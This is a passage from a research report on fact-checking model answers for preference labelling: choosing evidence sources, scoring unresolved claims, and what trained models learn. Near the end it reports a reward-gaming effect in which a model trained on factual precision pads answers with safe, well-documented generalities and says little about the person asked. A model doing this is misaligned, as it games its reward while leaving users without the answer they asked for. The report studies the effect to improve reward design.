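They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "supported" verdicts that are correct) and recall R (the share of true claims that the checker marks as supported):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the scores with semantic search, which matches meaning rather than exact words. "Supplied evidence" means the passages that came with each dataset. The last column gives the score a checker would get by answering "supported" every time, calculated from the number of true and false claims in each set.

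| Dataset | Claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Supplied evidence | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 693 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA | 890 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| CoVert | 264 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes concluded that PubMed is better for technical claims and Wikipedia for popular ones. But PubMed's lead on technical claims is small, and on PubMedQA it depends on the search method. With BM25 keyword search, Wikipedia scored higher on that dataset, 73.1 to 70.3. Wikipedia's lead on popular claims is larger, probably partly because its plain wording resembles the way people ask about their health.

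Vladika and Matthes call Google's high scores on SciFact and PubMedQA an artefact. The claims in both sets come from PubMed abstracts, and Google can find the exact sentence a claim came from. This would explain why Google almost equals the supplied evidence on SciFact and beats it on PubMedQA. A claim that a language model has just written usually has no such source sentence on the web. HealthFC and CoVert are more realistic in this respect, and Google scored lower than Wikipedia on both.

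More seriously, the last column of the table shows that no source beats always answering "supported" by more than a fraction of a point, except Google on the two sets with leaked sentences. On CoVert, even the supplied evidence scores lower than that constant answer. The published precision and recall figures show why, since the checker accepted about 100 of HealthFC's 125 false claims with either PubMed or Wikipedia. Wikipedia scored higher than PubMed there almost entirely because the checker recognised more of the true claims with it.

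On SciFact, F1 differed little between the two sources, but the checker wrongly accepted about 130 of the 237 false claims with PubMed and about 173 with Wikipedia. That is a real advantage for PubMed, since a labeller needs to catch false claims. On PubMedQA, however, the checker accepted fewer false claims with Wikipedia. DeBERTa is a small model by current standards, and a newer judge might reject more false claims. The study is modest evidence for matching the source to the claim.

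The study also can't show which source covers more claims. Vladika and Matthes removed every claim labelled "not enough information", because the datasets define that label differently. This cut HealthFC from 750 claims to 327 and SciFact from 1,109 to 693. In HealthFC, the label means that clinical trials gave no conclusive answer, so the test left out more than half of the questions people had asked. The checker also had no "unresolved" verdict. The scores therefore measure accuracy on settled claims, but someone labelling preference pairs also has to deal with unsettled ones.

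### Passages that mislead

One HealthFC question is whether regular vitamin C prevents colds, which it does not. The checker picked a sentence from PubMed about the effect of regular supplements on how long colds last and how severe they are, which suggested that patients might try vitamin C as a treatment. DeBERTa incorrectly labelled this as support for prevention. The checker also picked a sentence from Wikipedia citing a review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of many medical studies. That sentence said vitamin C does not make colds less common in the general population, and DeBERTa correctly labelled the claim as refuted.

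In this case, the PubMed abstract that misled the checker came from a Cochrane review by Hemilä and Chalker. Vladika and Matthes present it as a standalone study and contrast it with a review that did not mislead the checker. The checker went wrong because the sentence it picked was about duration and treatment rather than prevention. Choosing reviews doesn't help if the checker then picks a sentence about a different outcome.

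Their other examples fit the explanation better. For the false claim that ginkgo relieves tinnitus, the checker found a 1998 paper that listed tinnitus among the conditions people take ginkgo for. Wikipedia's article on ginkgo cites systematic reviews that found no evidence of a benefit. Across the 327 HealthFC claims, the sentences retrieved from Wikipedia mentioned systematic reviews 89 times and Cochrane reviews 60 times. So Wikipedia's editors have already done some of the weighing of studies on popular medical questions.

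Wikipedia failed on narrower questions. For the false claim that macrolides, a group of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks, the checker retrieved only a description of their chemical structure, and DeBERTa returned "supported". The right verdict was "unresolved", which the pipeline didn't offer. For the TMEM27 claim, semantic search returned a PubMed abstract about a different protein, TMEM2, while keyword search found the right abstract. Running both kinds of search is a good idea when claims name genes, drugs or statutes.

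Misleading passages are common in medical corpora. Huang, Dai and colleagues had a language model rate 200 passages from each search method on whether they matched the claim's subject and patient group, came from a reliable source, directly affirmed or contradicted the claim, and were sensibly cut pieces of text. Only 14.5% of passages from the best search method met all these criteria, compared with 2% from MedCPT. One good passage can be enough to check a claim. The checker received ten passages per claim, so on average it got about 1.5 good ones per claim from the best method and one for every five claims from MedCPT.

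Matching the patient group was especially difficult, and only 27% of the best method's passages matched it exactly. A claim might give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams when the passage gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. A trial in men under 65 may not show whether a claim about everyone is true.

These weaknesses had a large effect on the verdicts. Practising clinicians had confirmed 86 sentences as factually wrong in answers on mental health and pregnancy care. A checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refuted something in only 25.6% of those sentences when it used the medical corpus and its best search method, 17.4% with Google, and 15.1% with Google Scholar. The differences between individual sources were not statistically significant, so the result doesn't establish that the corpus is better, but it does show that moving to the open web didn't solve the problem.

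One of these sentences equated dizziness on standing with orthostatic hypotension. The condition is a fall in blood pressure, and dizziness is one of its symptoms. The medical corpus supplied the clinical definition, and the checker refuted the claim. Google supplied hospital pages for patients, including one from UCLA Health that put the medical term in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up", and the checker judged the claim supported. These pages all come from respectable institutions, so a filter for trustworthy websites would have let them through, and a labeller using them would have rewarded the less precise answer.

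### Law depends on place and date

A legal source can be genuine, relevant and accurate and still lead to the wrong label. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but another paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker that retrieves only the 30-day paragraph will support the wrong answer.

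Taranukhin and Shwartz propose separate labels for a source that doesn't address the claim, a source that doesn't apply to the case, and a question on which the law is unsettled. They tried the labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the results don't show how often such errors happen. But the distinctions are useful for labelling, because a rule from one state doesn't refute a claim about another. The claim should stay unresolved until the checker finds the law that applies.

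Dates matter too, because courts overturn earlier decisions. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is a test of 6,294 everyday statements about law, built from summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases. It has a separate label for statements that rest on a decision the court later overruled. A checker that finds only the older case would mark such a statement as supported.

Putta and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did worse with unrestricted web search than with no search, because it often retrieved irrelevant or only loosely related cases. But relying on a model's memory is also risky. In the *CLAIMGATE* test, taking away the checker's documents raised the number of serious errors on 141 claims from 5 to 20, partly because the model was confident and often wrong about state traffic law. Models have probably read far more about Supreme Court cases than about state traffic rules. For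 both, a collection of current law from the right jurisdiction is a safer source than memory or the open web.

### Measuring whether a source suits the claims

Stammbach and colleagues looked for a way to choose a source without first labelling claims by hand. Their checker already gives every retrieved sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be evidence for or against the claim. They took the highest score for each claim and averaged these over the whole set:

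$$Q(B) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\ \max_{s\in B(x)} \hat{e}(s,x)$$

Here C is the set of claims, B(x) is the set of sentences retrieved from source B for claim x, and ê(s,x) is the evidence score of sentence s. On SciFact, the scientific abstracts scored 0.54, Google 0.41 and Wikipedia 0.16, and their accuracies followed the same order (60%, 50% and 39%). Over six sets of claims and four sources, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.49. The correlation for BM25, which measures shared words, was −0.05, so a source that uses the same vocabulary as the claims isn't necessarily suitable.

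Picking the source with the highest average score gave the best accuracy on five of the six sets. But a high score means only that the source's sentences look like evidence. On statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, Google had the highest score (0.59) and the best accuracy, but that accuracy was just 26%. With Google's snippets, the checker accepted about 70% of the false statements and refuted none. A labeller who relied on the score alone would have chosen Google, and the resulting labels would have favoured false claims. The score can help draw up a shortlist, but someone still has to check a sample of the verdicts.

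Stammbach and colleagues also tried choosing a source separately for each claim. Average accuracy was lower than with one source for each set of claims, partly because the checker became overconfident, giving definite verdicts on claims it should have left unresolved.

### Combining sources and recording disagreement

Stammbach and colleagues gained little from using every source at once instead of choosing one. On SciFact, the combined sources reached 59%, against 60% for the abstracts alone. On the claims from search queries, they reached 54%, against 61% for Google alone. The checker passes only five sentences to its judge, so sentences from a weak source can displace better ones. In one case, the abstracts contained the trial that refuted a claim about stem cells and infections after kidney transplants, but when Google's results were also available, the checker selected vaguer sentences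 from them and left the claim unresolved.

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, had more success with a system that keeps the best sentences from each source. It searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both the claim and its opposite, so that the search doesn't favour pages that agree with the claim. A language model then judges the claim on the merged evidence. Biswas and Uzuner tested five models on four sets of claims. On AVeriTeC, a set of disputed social and political claims, merging raised the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 405B, from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4%. On LIAR, a set of statements by politicians, all five models did worse with merged evidence than with Google alone, and Llama 405B's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 32.0%.

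The reported gains on SciFact are less certain because the comparison is between merged evidence and single sources searched with only the original claim. When the single sources also included results from the second search, merging beat the best of them for only two of the five models.

The search for opposites also needs care. In one of the paper's examples, the model turned "a deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into a claim that a surplus decreases it, which is a different claim, and both could be true. The formula for removing duplicates also appears to discard both copies of any sentence that both searches find, although such sentences may be the most relevant. Anyone using the method should keep one copy.

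Their record of disagreement is more useful for labelling. The model judges each claim separately on the evidence from each source, and Biswas and Uzuner record the logarithm of the probability it gives to its chosen verdict. A probability of 0.9 becomes −0.11, and one of 0.5 becomes −0.69. Confidence was generally highest when all three sources led to the same verdict and lowest when all three differed. Biswas and Uzuner treat a wide spread between the three values as a sign of disagreement. A labeller needs to store the verdicts as well as the values, because a model can give a probability of 0.9 to "supported" with PubMed and 0.9 to "refuted" with Wikipedia, and the spread between those two values would be zero.

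### A selection procedure

The source should match the kind of claim the answers make. Wikipedia is a reasonable first choice for everyday health questions, especially where its articles cite reviews. Narrow research findings need PubMed, while doses and diagnostic criteria need clinical reference works and guidelines. Legal claims need the current law of the relevant jurisdiction, and claims about a particular patient need that patient's record.

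Before labelling thousands of answers, it is worth testing the candidate sources on a couple of hundred claims from the model's own output, with the same search method and judge for each source. The labeller can then compare how many claims each source leaves unresolved and read some of those cases to see whether the evidence was missing or the search failed. The sample should include claims known to be false because, as HealthFC shows, a checker that accepts nearly everything can get a respectable F1 score.

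A systematic review should outrank a single study, but it still has to address the same treatment, outcome and group of people as the claim, which the vitamin C sentence did not. For a finding too new or too narrow to have a review, a single study may be the only evidence, and the stored label should record that.

Each passage in a specialist corpus needs a publication date. The corpus that Huang, Dai and colleagues used has no dates for its passages, so a checker can't tell current medical advice from advice that doctors have abandoned. A labeller building a new corpus can keep the dates and, for law, note which rulings later courts have overturned.

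The rule for conflicts also has to be set before labelling begins, or whoever applies it may be swayed by which answer it favours. It could sensibly prefer evidence that fits the claim's population or jurisdiction, then a review over a single study, then the more recent of two comparable sources. If the conflict remains, the claim is marked unresolved, with a note that the sources disagree. Experts often can't settle such cases either. In the last round of the study by Joseph and colleagues, agreement on the overall verdicts was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study by Huang, Dai and colleagues, the number of sentences labelled wrong fell from 225 to 86 after clinicians reviewed the original annotations.

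Suppose two answers about colds share four supported claims, but one adds that regular vitamin C prevents colds and the other adds that it doesn't. If the labeller uses only the misleading PubMed sentence, the false answer scores 100% and the true answer 80%. Using only the Wikipedia sentence reverses the scores. If the labeller uses both sources and can't rank them, the fifth claim is unresolved in both answers. The answers then tie, however much credit unresolved claims get, and the labeller discards the pair. Losing one training pair does much less harm than teaching the model that vitamin C prevents colds. If the rule instead requires evidence to concern the same outcome as the claim, the labeller excludes the PubMed sentence and labels the pair correctly.

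## Scoring claims the source cannot settle

The two answers about colds tied because they had the same number of supported claims and one unresolved claim each. More often, one answer has more unresolved claims than the other, and the label can then depend on how much credit each unresolved claim gets.

### One formula for the rules

Suppose an answer has S supported claims, R refuted claims and U unresolved claims, which makes N = S + R + U in total. A supported claim earns one point and a refuted claim earns nothing. If an unresolved claim earns w points, the score is

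$$\text{score} = \frac{S + wU}{N}$$

Count-as-false scoring sets w to 0, so the score is factual precision, S/N. The neutral rule sets w to ½. Contradiction-only scoring sets w to 1, and the score becomes 1 − R/N, so only refuted claims can lower it.

Another way to apply the neutral rule is to give +1 for a supported claim, 0 for an unresolved one and −1 for a refuted one, and then average over the claims. The result, (S − R)/N, is twice the neutral score minus one, so it always ranks answers in the same order. Averaging is essential because, if a labeller only adds up the points, an answer with 20 supported and 10 refuted claims scores 10 and beats an answer with nine claims that are all supported.

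Dropping removes the unresolved claims from the count and leaves S/(S + R). It looks like a refusal to judge them, but the same score results from setting w to S/(S + R):

$$\frac{S + U\cdot\frac{S}{S+R}}{N} = \frac{S\,(S+R+U)}{(S+R)\,N} = \frac{S}{S+R}$$

So dropping an answer's unresolved claims means assuming that they are true as often as its settled ones. If the source settles none of the claims, the answer gets no score.

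The table applies the four rules to three invented answers to the same prompt, with ten claims each.

| Answer | S | R | U | Count-as-false | Neutral | Contradiction-only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B beats A under count-as-false because it has one more supported claim. A beats B under every other rule because it has one refuted claim and B has three. The source contains almost nothing relevant to E, which beats B under dropping and contradiction-only scoring but loses to B under count-as-false and the neutral rule.

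The order changes as w increases. A and B tie at w = 1/3, where 6 + 3w = 7. E overtakes B at w = 2/3 and A at w = 5/6. However, if one answer has both a larger share of supported claims and a smaller share of refuted ones, it wins under all four rules. The choice of rule also makes no difference when both answers have the same share of unresolved claims, as in the example about colds.

The value of w also determines whether adding a claim the source can't settle raises or lowers an answer's score. Suppose B gains an eleventh claim of this kind. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.64 under count-as-false and to 0.68 under the neutral rule, rises to 0.73 under contradiction-only scoring, and stays the same under dropping. In general, an extra unresolved claim raises an answer's score if w is higher than its current score. Even the neutral rule therefore changes scores when such claims are added,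 raising those below one half and lowering those above it.

### The credit that would be right on average

If a labeller wants the score to estimate how much of an answer is true, an unresolved claim should get credit equal to q, the probability that it is true. This probability depends on p, the share of all claims that are true; c, the chance that the source confirms a true claim (its coverage); and d, the chance that the source refutes a false one.

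A claim can end up unresolved in two ways. It may be true and unconfirmed, which happens with probability p(1 − c), or false and unrefuted, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The share of unresolved claims that are true is therefore

$$q = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

This derivation assumes that the checker never confirms a false claim or refutes a true one, and that c and d are the same for all the claims in question. Neither assumption holds exactly, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

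Suppose a source has c = 0.5 and d = 0.3, and 80% of a model's claims are true. Of 100 claims, the source confirms 40 of the 80 true ones and refutes 6 of the 20 false ones. That leaves 54 unresolved, of which 40 are true, so q is 0.74. If only 40% of the model's claims are true, the same source leaves 62 unresolved, of which 20 are true, so q is 0.32.

With q = 0.74 as the credit, A scores 0.82, E scores 0.77 and B scores 0.70. With q = 0.32, B scores 0.700, A 0.697 and E 0.39. So the better answer depends on how reliable the model is on that subject, even though the verdicts are identical. (B would be an unusual answer in either case, since this source leaves more than half of all claims unresolved and B has none.)

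Counting unresolved claims as false is right when the source confirms nearly every true claim, because c is then close to 1 and q is close to 0. Contradiction-only scoring is right when the source refutes nearly every false claim, because d and q are then both close to 1. Dropping unresolved claims is right when c equals d, because they are then as likely to be true as resolved claims.

c is probably larger than d in most cases. Reference works record what happened and seldom list what didn't, so nothing in them contradicts an invented gift to charity. When c is larger, dropping unresolved claims gives too much credit. In the illustration with the more reliable model, the source settles 46 claims and supports 40 of them, so dropping the unresolved claims amounts to crediting each with 0.87, when the right figure is 0.74. With the less reliable model, each gets 0.53 when the right figure is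 0.32.

The value of d also depends on the kind of error. A source that gives Elin Torvald's birth year refutes every wrong year, but it can't refute an invented teaching post unless it covers her career closely. One answer can contain both kinds of claim, so even a well-chosen q averages over claims that should get different credit.

A labeller also cannot work out q from the verdicts alone, because the verdict counts provide only two independent numbers for three unknowns (p, c and d). In the illustration with p = 0.8, the source supports 40% of all claims and refutes 6%. A model with p = 0.5 and a source with c = 0.8 and d = 0.12 produce the same percentages, but q is then 0.19 instead of 0.74. To narrow q down, someone has to look up a sample of the unresolved claims in a better source.

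The evidence on real claims gives only rough lower limits for the credit. Min and colleagues confirmed three of 30 claims using sources outside Wikipedia, which suggests a credit of at least 0.1. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators overturned 35% of the VeriScore rejections on which they agreed with each other. If those claims are true, a rejected claim deserves a credit of about a third on average, before counting the true claims for which the search found nothing. The ranking of A and B reverses at roughly that credit. However, both figures come from small samples and include some refuted claims along with unresolved ones.

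### The case for each rule

If a score means support from a chosen source, as Min and colleagues intended, an unresolved claim has failed the test. An omission can also be good evidence of falsehood, as with the film role missing from both the actress's article and the film's. For such claims, c is close to 1. Count-as-false also gives no credit for inventions that are hard to look up, and it requires only separating supported claims from the rest. However, it treats a true claim without retrieved support the same as a false one, as Amatya and colleagues point out.

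Contradiction-only scoring makes the opposite mistake of giving full credit to any falsehood the source can't refute, though it never penalises a true claim if the judge is accurate. Binary RAR, the reward used in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), works this way. It is one if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and zero otherwise.

They also tried a graded version, which takes the share of claims that the documents don't contradict. They argued that this reduces the noise from failed searches, because all answers get the same reward if every retrieved document is irrelevant. Count-as-false also gives all answers the same reward in that case, namely zero. The advantage of contradiction-only scoring is in cases where the search succeeds for some claims and fails for others. It gives two entirely true answers the same score of 1,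 whereas count-as-false gives a higher score to whichever answer happened to have a larger share of its claims confirmed by the search.

The principle works only if the documents would expose most errors. To help ensure this, Tong Chen and colleagues searched for up to ten web pages per prompt, using a reference answer as the query, and discarded prompts for which they retrieved fewer than three. Someone labelling answers about obscure people would have to discard many prompts under the same rule.

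Contradiction-only scoring also produces many ties, because refuted claims are rare. Saeed and Razniewski checked up to ten claims per gpt-5-mini article and found that, on subjects Wikipedia covers, it contradicted 1.2% of the claims. If refuted claims fell at random among articles with ten claims each, 89% of articles would have none. In 79% of pairs, both articles would score a perfect 1 and the labeller would discard the pair. Weaker models make more errors, so they would produce fewer ties. But Tong Chen and colleagues didn't build DPO pairs from Binary RAR because, they said, its all-or-nothing scores made generating the data inefficient.

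The neutral rule hedges against not knowing q, since a credit of ½ is never wrong by more than ½, while a credit of 0 or 1 can be wrong by as much as 1. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give more specific reasons for partial credit. Some of the claims their checker couldn't decide may be accurate but lack context, some may reflect outdated training data, and others are plausible combinations of known facts that no web page confirms. They chose a weight of ½ after examining examples by hand, so it should suit their own data best. Their data were answers to everyday requests, such as travel itineraries and medical questions, checked with up to five rounds of web search. A checker that searches only once leaves more true claims unresolved, which would justify a higher credit.

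Unlike a fixed w, dropping adjusts the credit for unresolved claims to each answer's own record. This is useful because an answer with three refuted claims out of ten probably has more errors among its unresolved claims than an answer with none. Dropping also works well when verdicts are missing for reasons unrelated to truth. If a search service fails for a random tenth of the claims, c and d fall in the same proportion for those claims (to zero), and leaving those claims out is the fairest treatment. The weakness is that an answer's record may be very short. E scores 1.00 because of a single supported claim, and would have scored zero if the source had refuted it.

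Saeed and Razniewski report results under two of the rules, calling S/N the "true rate" and S/(S + R) "precision". On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the true rate is 68.4%, while dropping the unresolved claims from the same totals gives about 98%. A labeller has to choose one rule, because a preference pair needs a single score.

### Verdicts and scores in published systems

A checker may return different verdicts from the labels used in scoring. VeriScore's automatic checker returns only the merged labels that Song and colleagues adopted, "supported" and "unsupported". Tong Chen and colleagues kept all three verdicts in the prompt for the claim-by-claim checker that they compared with Binary RAR. They then used those verdicts to compute the share of supported claims for one reward (w = 0) and the share of uncontradicted claims for another (w = 1).

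The training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested include FLAME and FactGRPO. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pairs the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision. FactGRPO, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), bases its reward partly on VeriScore's counts.

| System | Verdicts the checker can return | Effect of an unresolved claim on the score | Nearest rule |
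|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | true, false | no credit if the checker answers "false" | count-as-false |
| SAFE | supported, not supported | no credit; claims judged irrelevant leave the count | count-as-false |
| VeriScore | supported, unsupported | no credit | count-as-false |
| FactBench | supported, unsupported, undecidable | half an error | neutral, with a different adjustment for length |
| LLMpedia | supported, refuted, insufficient | no credit in the true rate; left out of precision | count-as-false and drop |
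| FLAME | true, false | no credit if the checker answers "false" | count-as-false |
| FactAlign | supported, not supported | no credit | count-as-false |
| FactGRPO | VeriScore's verdicts | no credit | count-as-false, plus other terms |
| Binary RAR | contradiction, no contradiction (for the whole answer) | no effect | contradiction-only, all or nothing |

Counting unresolved claims as false is the usual choice, especially for training. Most of these systems adopted it along with a two-way checker. Because of several details, the actual treatment of unresolved claims differs from what the table suggests.

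#### Forced choices

FActScore and FLAME give the checker passages and a claim and ask "True or False?". If the passages don't settle the claim, the checker still has to pick one. It may answer "true" because the claim sounds plausible or because it learned the fact in training. The unresolved claim then gets credit, even though the formula gives such claims none (w = 0).

Min and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. With a small Llama model as the judge, ChatGPT's biographies scored 75.4%, while human fact-checkers gave them 58.3%. For a gap that large, the judge must have accepted roughly two fifths or more of the claims that people had not marked as supported. Some of these claims were irrelevant to the prompt rather than unresolved, so the figure isn't a clean estimate of w. Min and colleagues largely corrected the problem by requiring claims to pass a second test as well,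 which measures how well the source's text predicts the words of the claim. The biographies then scored 58.7%.

FLAME's procedure probably makes forced choices more common. Lin and colleagues search Wikipedia with the user's instruction, rather than the individual claim, and give the checker ten passages. A request for Elin Torvald's biography might return ten passages about her in general and none about her teaching. They ranked answers by number of errors, once using the checker and once using human annotations, and the rank correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no agreement and 1 a perfect match. That is weak, although forced choices are only one possible reason.

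#### Words that change meaning between systems

VeriScore uses "unsupported" for both refuted and unresolved claims, whereas in FactBench, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use it only for claims on which the checker found confident evidence and label doubtful claims "undecidable". Anyone who combines labels from the two systems has to convert them to a common scheme first.

FactBench's "undecidable" is also broader than "unresolved" because it includes statements that depend on an unspecified standard, such as a claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the larger of two Llama 3.1 models had no higher factual precision than the smaller one, and they attribute this to its more subjective statements, which their checker often couldn't decide. A labeller who gives half credit to unresolved claims should therefore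 filter out vague and subjective statements first, or they will get half credit too.

#### Irrelevant claims

SAFE has a step that decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check, and it removes the others from the count. Song and colleagues found that this step also removes checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to judge relevance. Where their annotators agreed, the model was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the removed claims are disproportionately false or unresolved, these mistakes can raise an answer's score.

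In the human version of FActScore, annotators could mark claims as irrelevant, but those claims stayed in the denominator and received no credit. This considerably lowered the score of PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results. Annotators marked about 65% of its claims as supported, 11% as not supported and 15% as irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Removing the irrelevant claims would raise its published score from 71.5% to about 85%, while InstructGPT's would rise only from 42.5% to about 50%. Padding deserves some penalty in a preference pair, but scoring relevance separately would avoid treating it as false.

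#### Length and detail

FactBench uses a hallucination score, on which lower is better. It counts each unsupported claim as one error and each undecidable claim as half an error, then divides by the square root of the number of claims. In this report's notation:

$$H = \frac{R + \tfrac{1}{2}U}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This gives the same order as the neutral rule for answers of equal length, but may not when lengths differ. A scores 0.79, B 0.95 and E 1.42. An answer twice as long as A, with the same proportions of supported, refuted and unresolved claims, scores 1.12 and ranks below B. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted the score to remain sensitive to errors in long answers, and they used it to pick difficult prompts for a benchmark. In preference labelling, it would favour short answers.

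SAFE, VeriScore and FactAlign combine precision with a measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a maximum of 1. The combined score is F1@K. As long as S is no larger than K, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N+K}$$

An unresolved claim increases the denominator of this fraction by one without changing the numerator. In FactAlign, Huang and Chen set K to 100 and label an answer a good example if it scores above 0.75. An answer with 80 supported and 20 refuted claims scores 0.80 and passes, but adding 20 true claims that Wikipedia doesn't confirm lowers its score to 0.73, so it fails. (The formula printed in the paper counts all claims towards recall, but the published results fit the version that counts only supported claims.) FactAlign also labels individual sentences, and a single unresolved claim makes the whole sentence a bad example.

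FactGRPO's reward adds three terms, where λ and μ are adjustable weights:

$$r = \frac{S}{N+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The bracket is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 if it doesn't. Unresolved claims get no credit in the first two terms. A gets 0.55 from the first term and B gets 0.64, so B stays ahead unless the judge reverses the order. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model as a comparison, ranking answers by S/N and keeping a pair only if the scores differed by more than 0.1 and the lengths by no more than 10%. A and B differ by exactly 0.1, so this rule would exclude them. A margin like this removes some of the pairs that a small change in w would reverse, but A and E, which are 0.5 apart under count-as-false scoring, still change places under contradiction-only scoring.

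Binary RAR scores A and B as 0 and E as 1. Tong Chen and colleagues describe the goal as rewarding only answers that are entirely correct, but they prompt the checker to give full marks to information that is absent from the documents, provided nothing contradicts it. The checker reads the whole answer at once, which is two to four times faster than checking each claim separately but leaves no record of how many claims were unresolved.

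#### Two verdicts or three

People can apply a three-way scheme fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled 50 of the claims in Song and colleagues' study, and all three agreed on 82% of them. Automatic judges seem to have more trouble with "refuted". Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of their judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The reviewer found only 24 refuted claims among the 99, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. In a smaller sample with evidence from curated websites, at least three of ten "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

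How much such mistakes matter depends on w. If the judge calls a supported claim unresolved, the answer loses 1 − w points before division by N. If it calls an unresolved claim refuted, the answer loses w points. Count-as-false scoring (w = 0) therefore loses a full point for the first mistake and nothing for the second, while contradiction-only scoring (w = 1) does the reverse. The first mistake is probably more common, given how many of VeriScore's rejections the annotators overturned, which is a reason to give unresolved claims some credit. They shouldn't get full credit, because then only "refuted" verdicts would lower the score, and these are so few that a few mistaken ones can decide a pair.

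Claims with several parts need a further rule. Suppose an extractor produces "Elin Torvald, who was born in 1921, taught at a school in Tromsø", and the checker has only her Wikipedia article, which contradicts the birth year and doesn't mention the school. Under the prompt that Tong Chen and colleagues use, a claim is contradicted if the search results contradict something in it and inconclusive if they can't verify part of it, so this claim fits both labels. Treating it as refuted is safer, since at least part of it is false, and splitting it in two is better still.

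A three-way checker lets the labeller change the scoring rule later. If S, R and U are stored for every answer, recalculating all the labels with a different w takes seconds. If the checker recorded only "supported" and "not supported", the labeller would have to run it again on every unsupported claim.

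## What models learn from each rule

Relabelling stored verdicts takes seconds, but finding out what a model learns from the new labels takes a training run. Most published runs that bear on unresolved claims used online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and software scores each one immediately. DPO instead uses a fixed set of pairs from an earlier version of the model, so it can teach only preferences among answers that already exist. Online training exposes faults in a scoring rule more readily, because a model that happens to produce a kind of answer the rule overrates can learn to produce more of them. The online results therefore show what each rule encourages, but not how strongly a model trained with DPO would learn it.

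### Count-as-false: the FactGRPO experiments

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that a larger model had written in the style of real users. Llama wrote ten answers, with its reasoning, to each of 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the one with the highest factual precision. They used the other 4,000 for online training, in which Llama wrote four answers to each question and VeriScore counted the supported and unsupported claims. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

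Xilun Chen and colleagues trained their main model without the reward's term for the number of supported claims. They kept the precision term and gave a bonus of 0.1 to answers that a language model preferred to the untrained model's.

Their DPO comparison used the same 4,000 questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and, from the pairs that met their limits on score and length, kept the one with the widest gap in precision. Dropping questions with no such pair left 3,700 pairs. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more helpful.

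| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO, pairs ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and bonus (FactGRPO) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

FactGRPO gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims, while its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. DPO gained almost as much precision, 22.8 points, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Online training on precision alone also had a win rate below 50%. The loss of quality therefore seems to come at least partly from the precision score, and ranking pairs by S/N carries the same risk.

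Xilun Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final results, though with different language models doing the checking, and had no human check. Some of the drop in unsupported claims may come from the model leaving out true details that Google's snippets rarely confirm. An evaluation that counts unconfirmed claims as false can't distinguish that loss from a real reduction in errors.

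### Safe generalities

In an early experiment, the model had to answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" It wrote that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

When the reward is S/(N + 1), adding a claim raises it on average if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current reward. A textbook fact about immigration law nearly always meets this condition, but a true detail about a little-known person often doesn't, because the search may find no evidence for it.

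Suppose an answer makes six true claims about the invented botanist Elin Torvald, and web search confirms three. It scores 3/7, or 0.43. Another answer says the model knows little about her and makes ten well-known statements about mosses, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91. If the judge prefers the first answer, the bonus raises its score to only 0.53. The bonus can still determine which of two answers with similar precision ranks higher, which probably explains why it helped on average. But it is too small to correct the ranking when a model replaces an obscure subject with a well-documented one.

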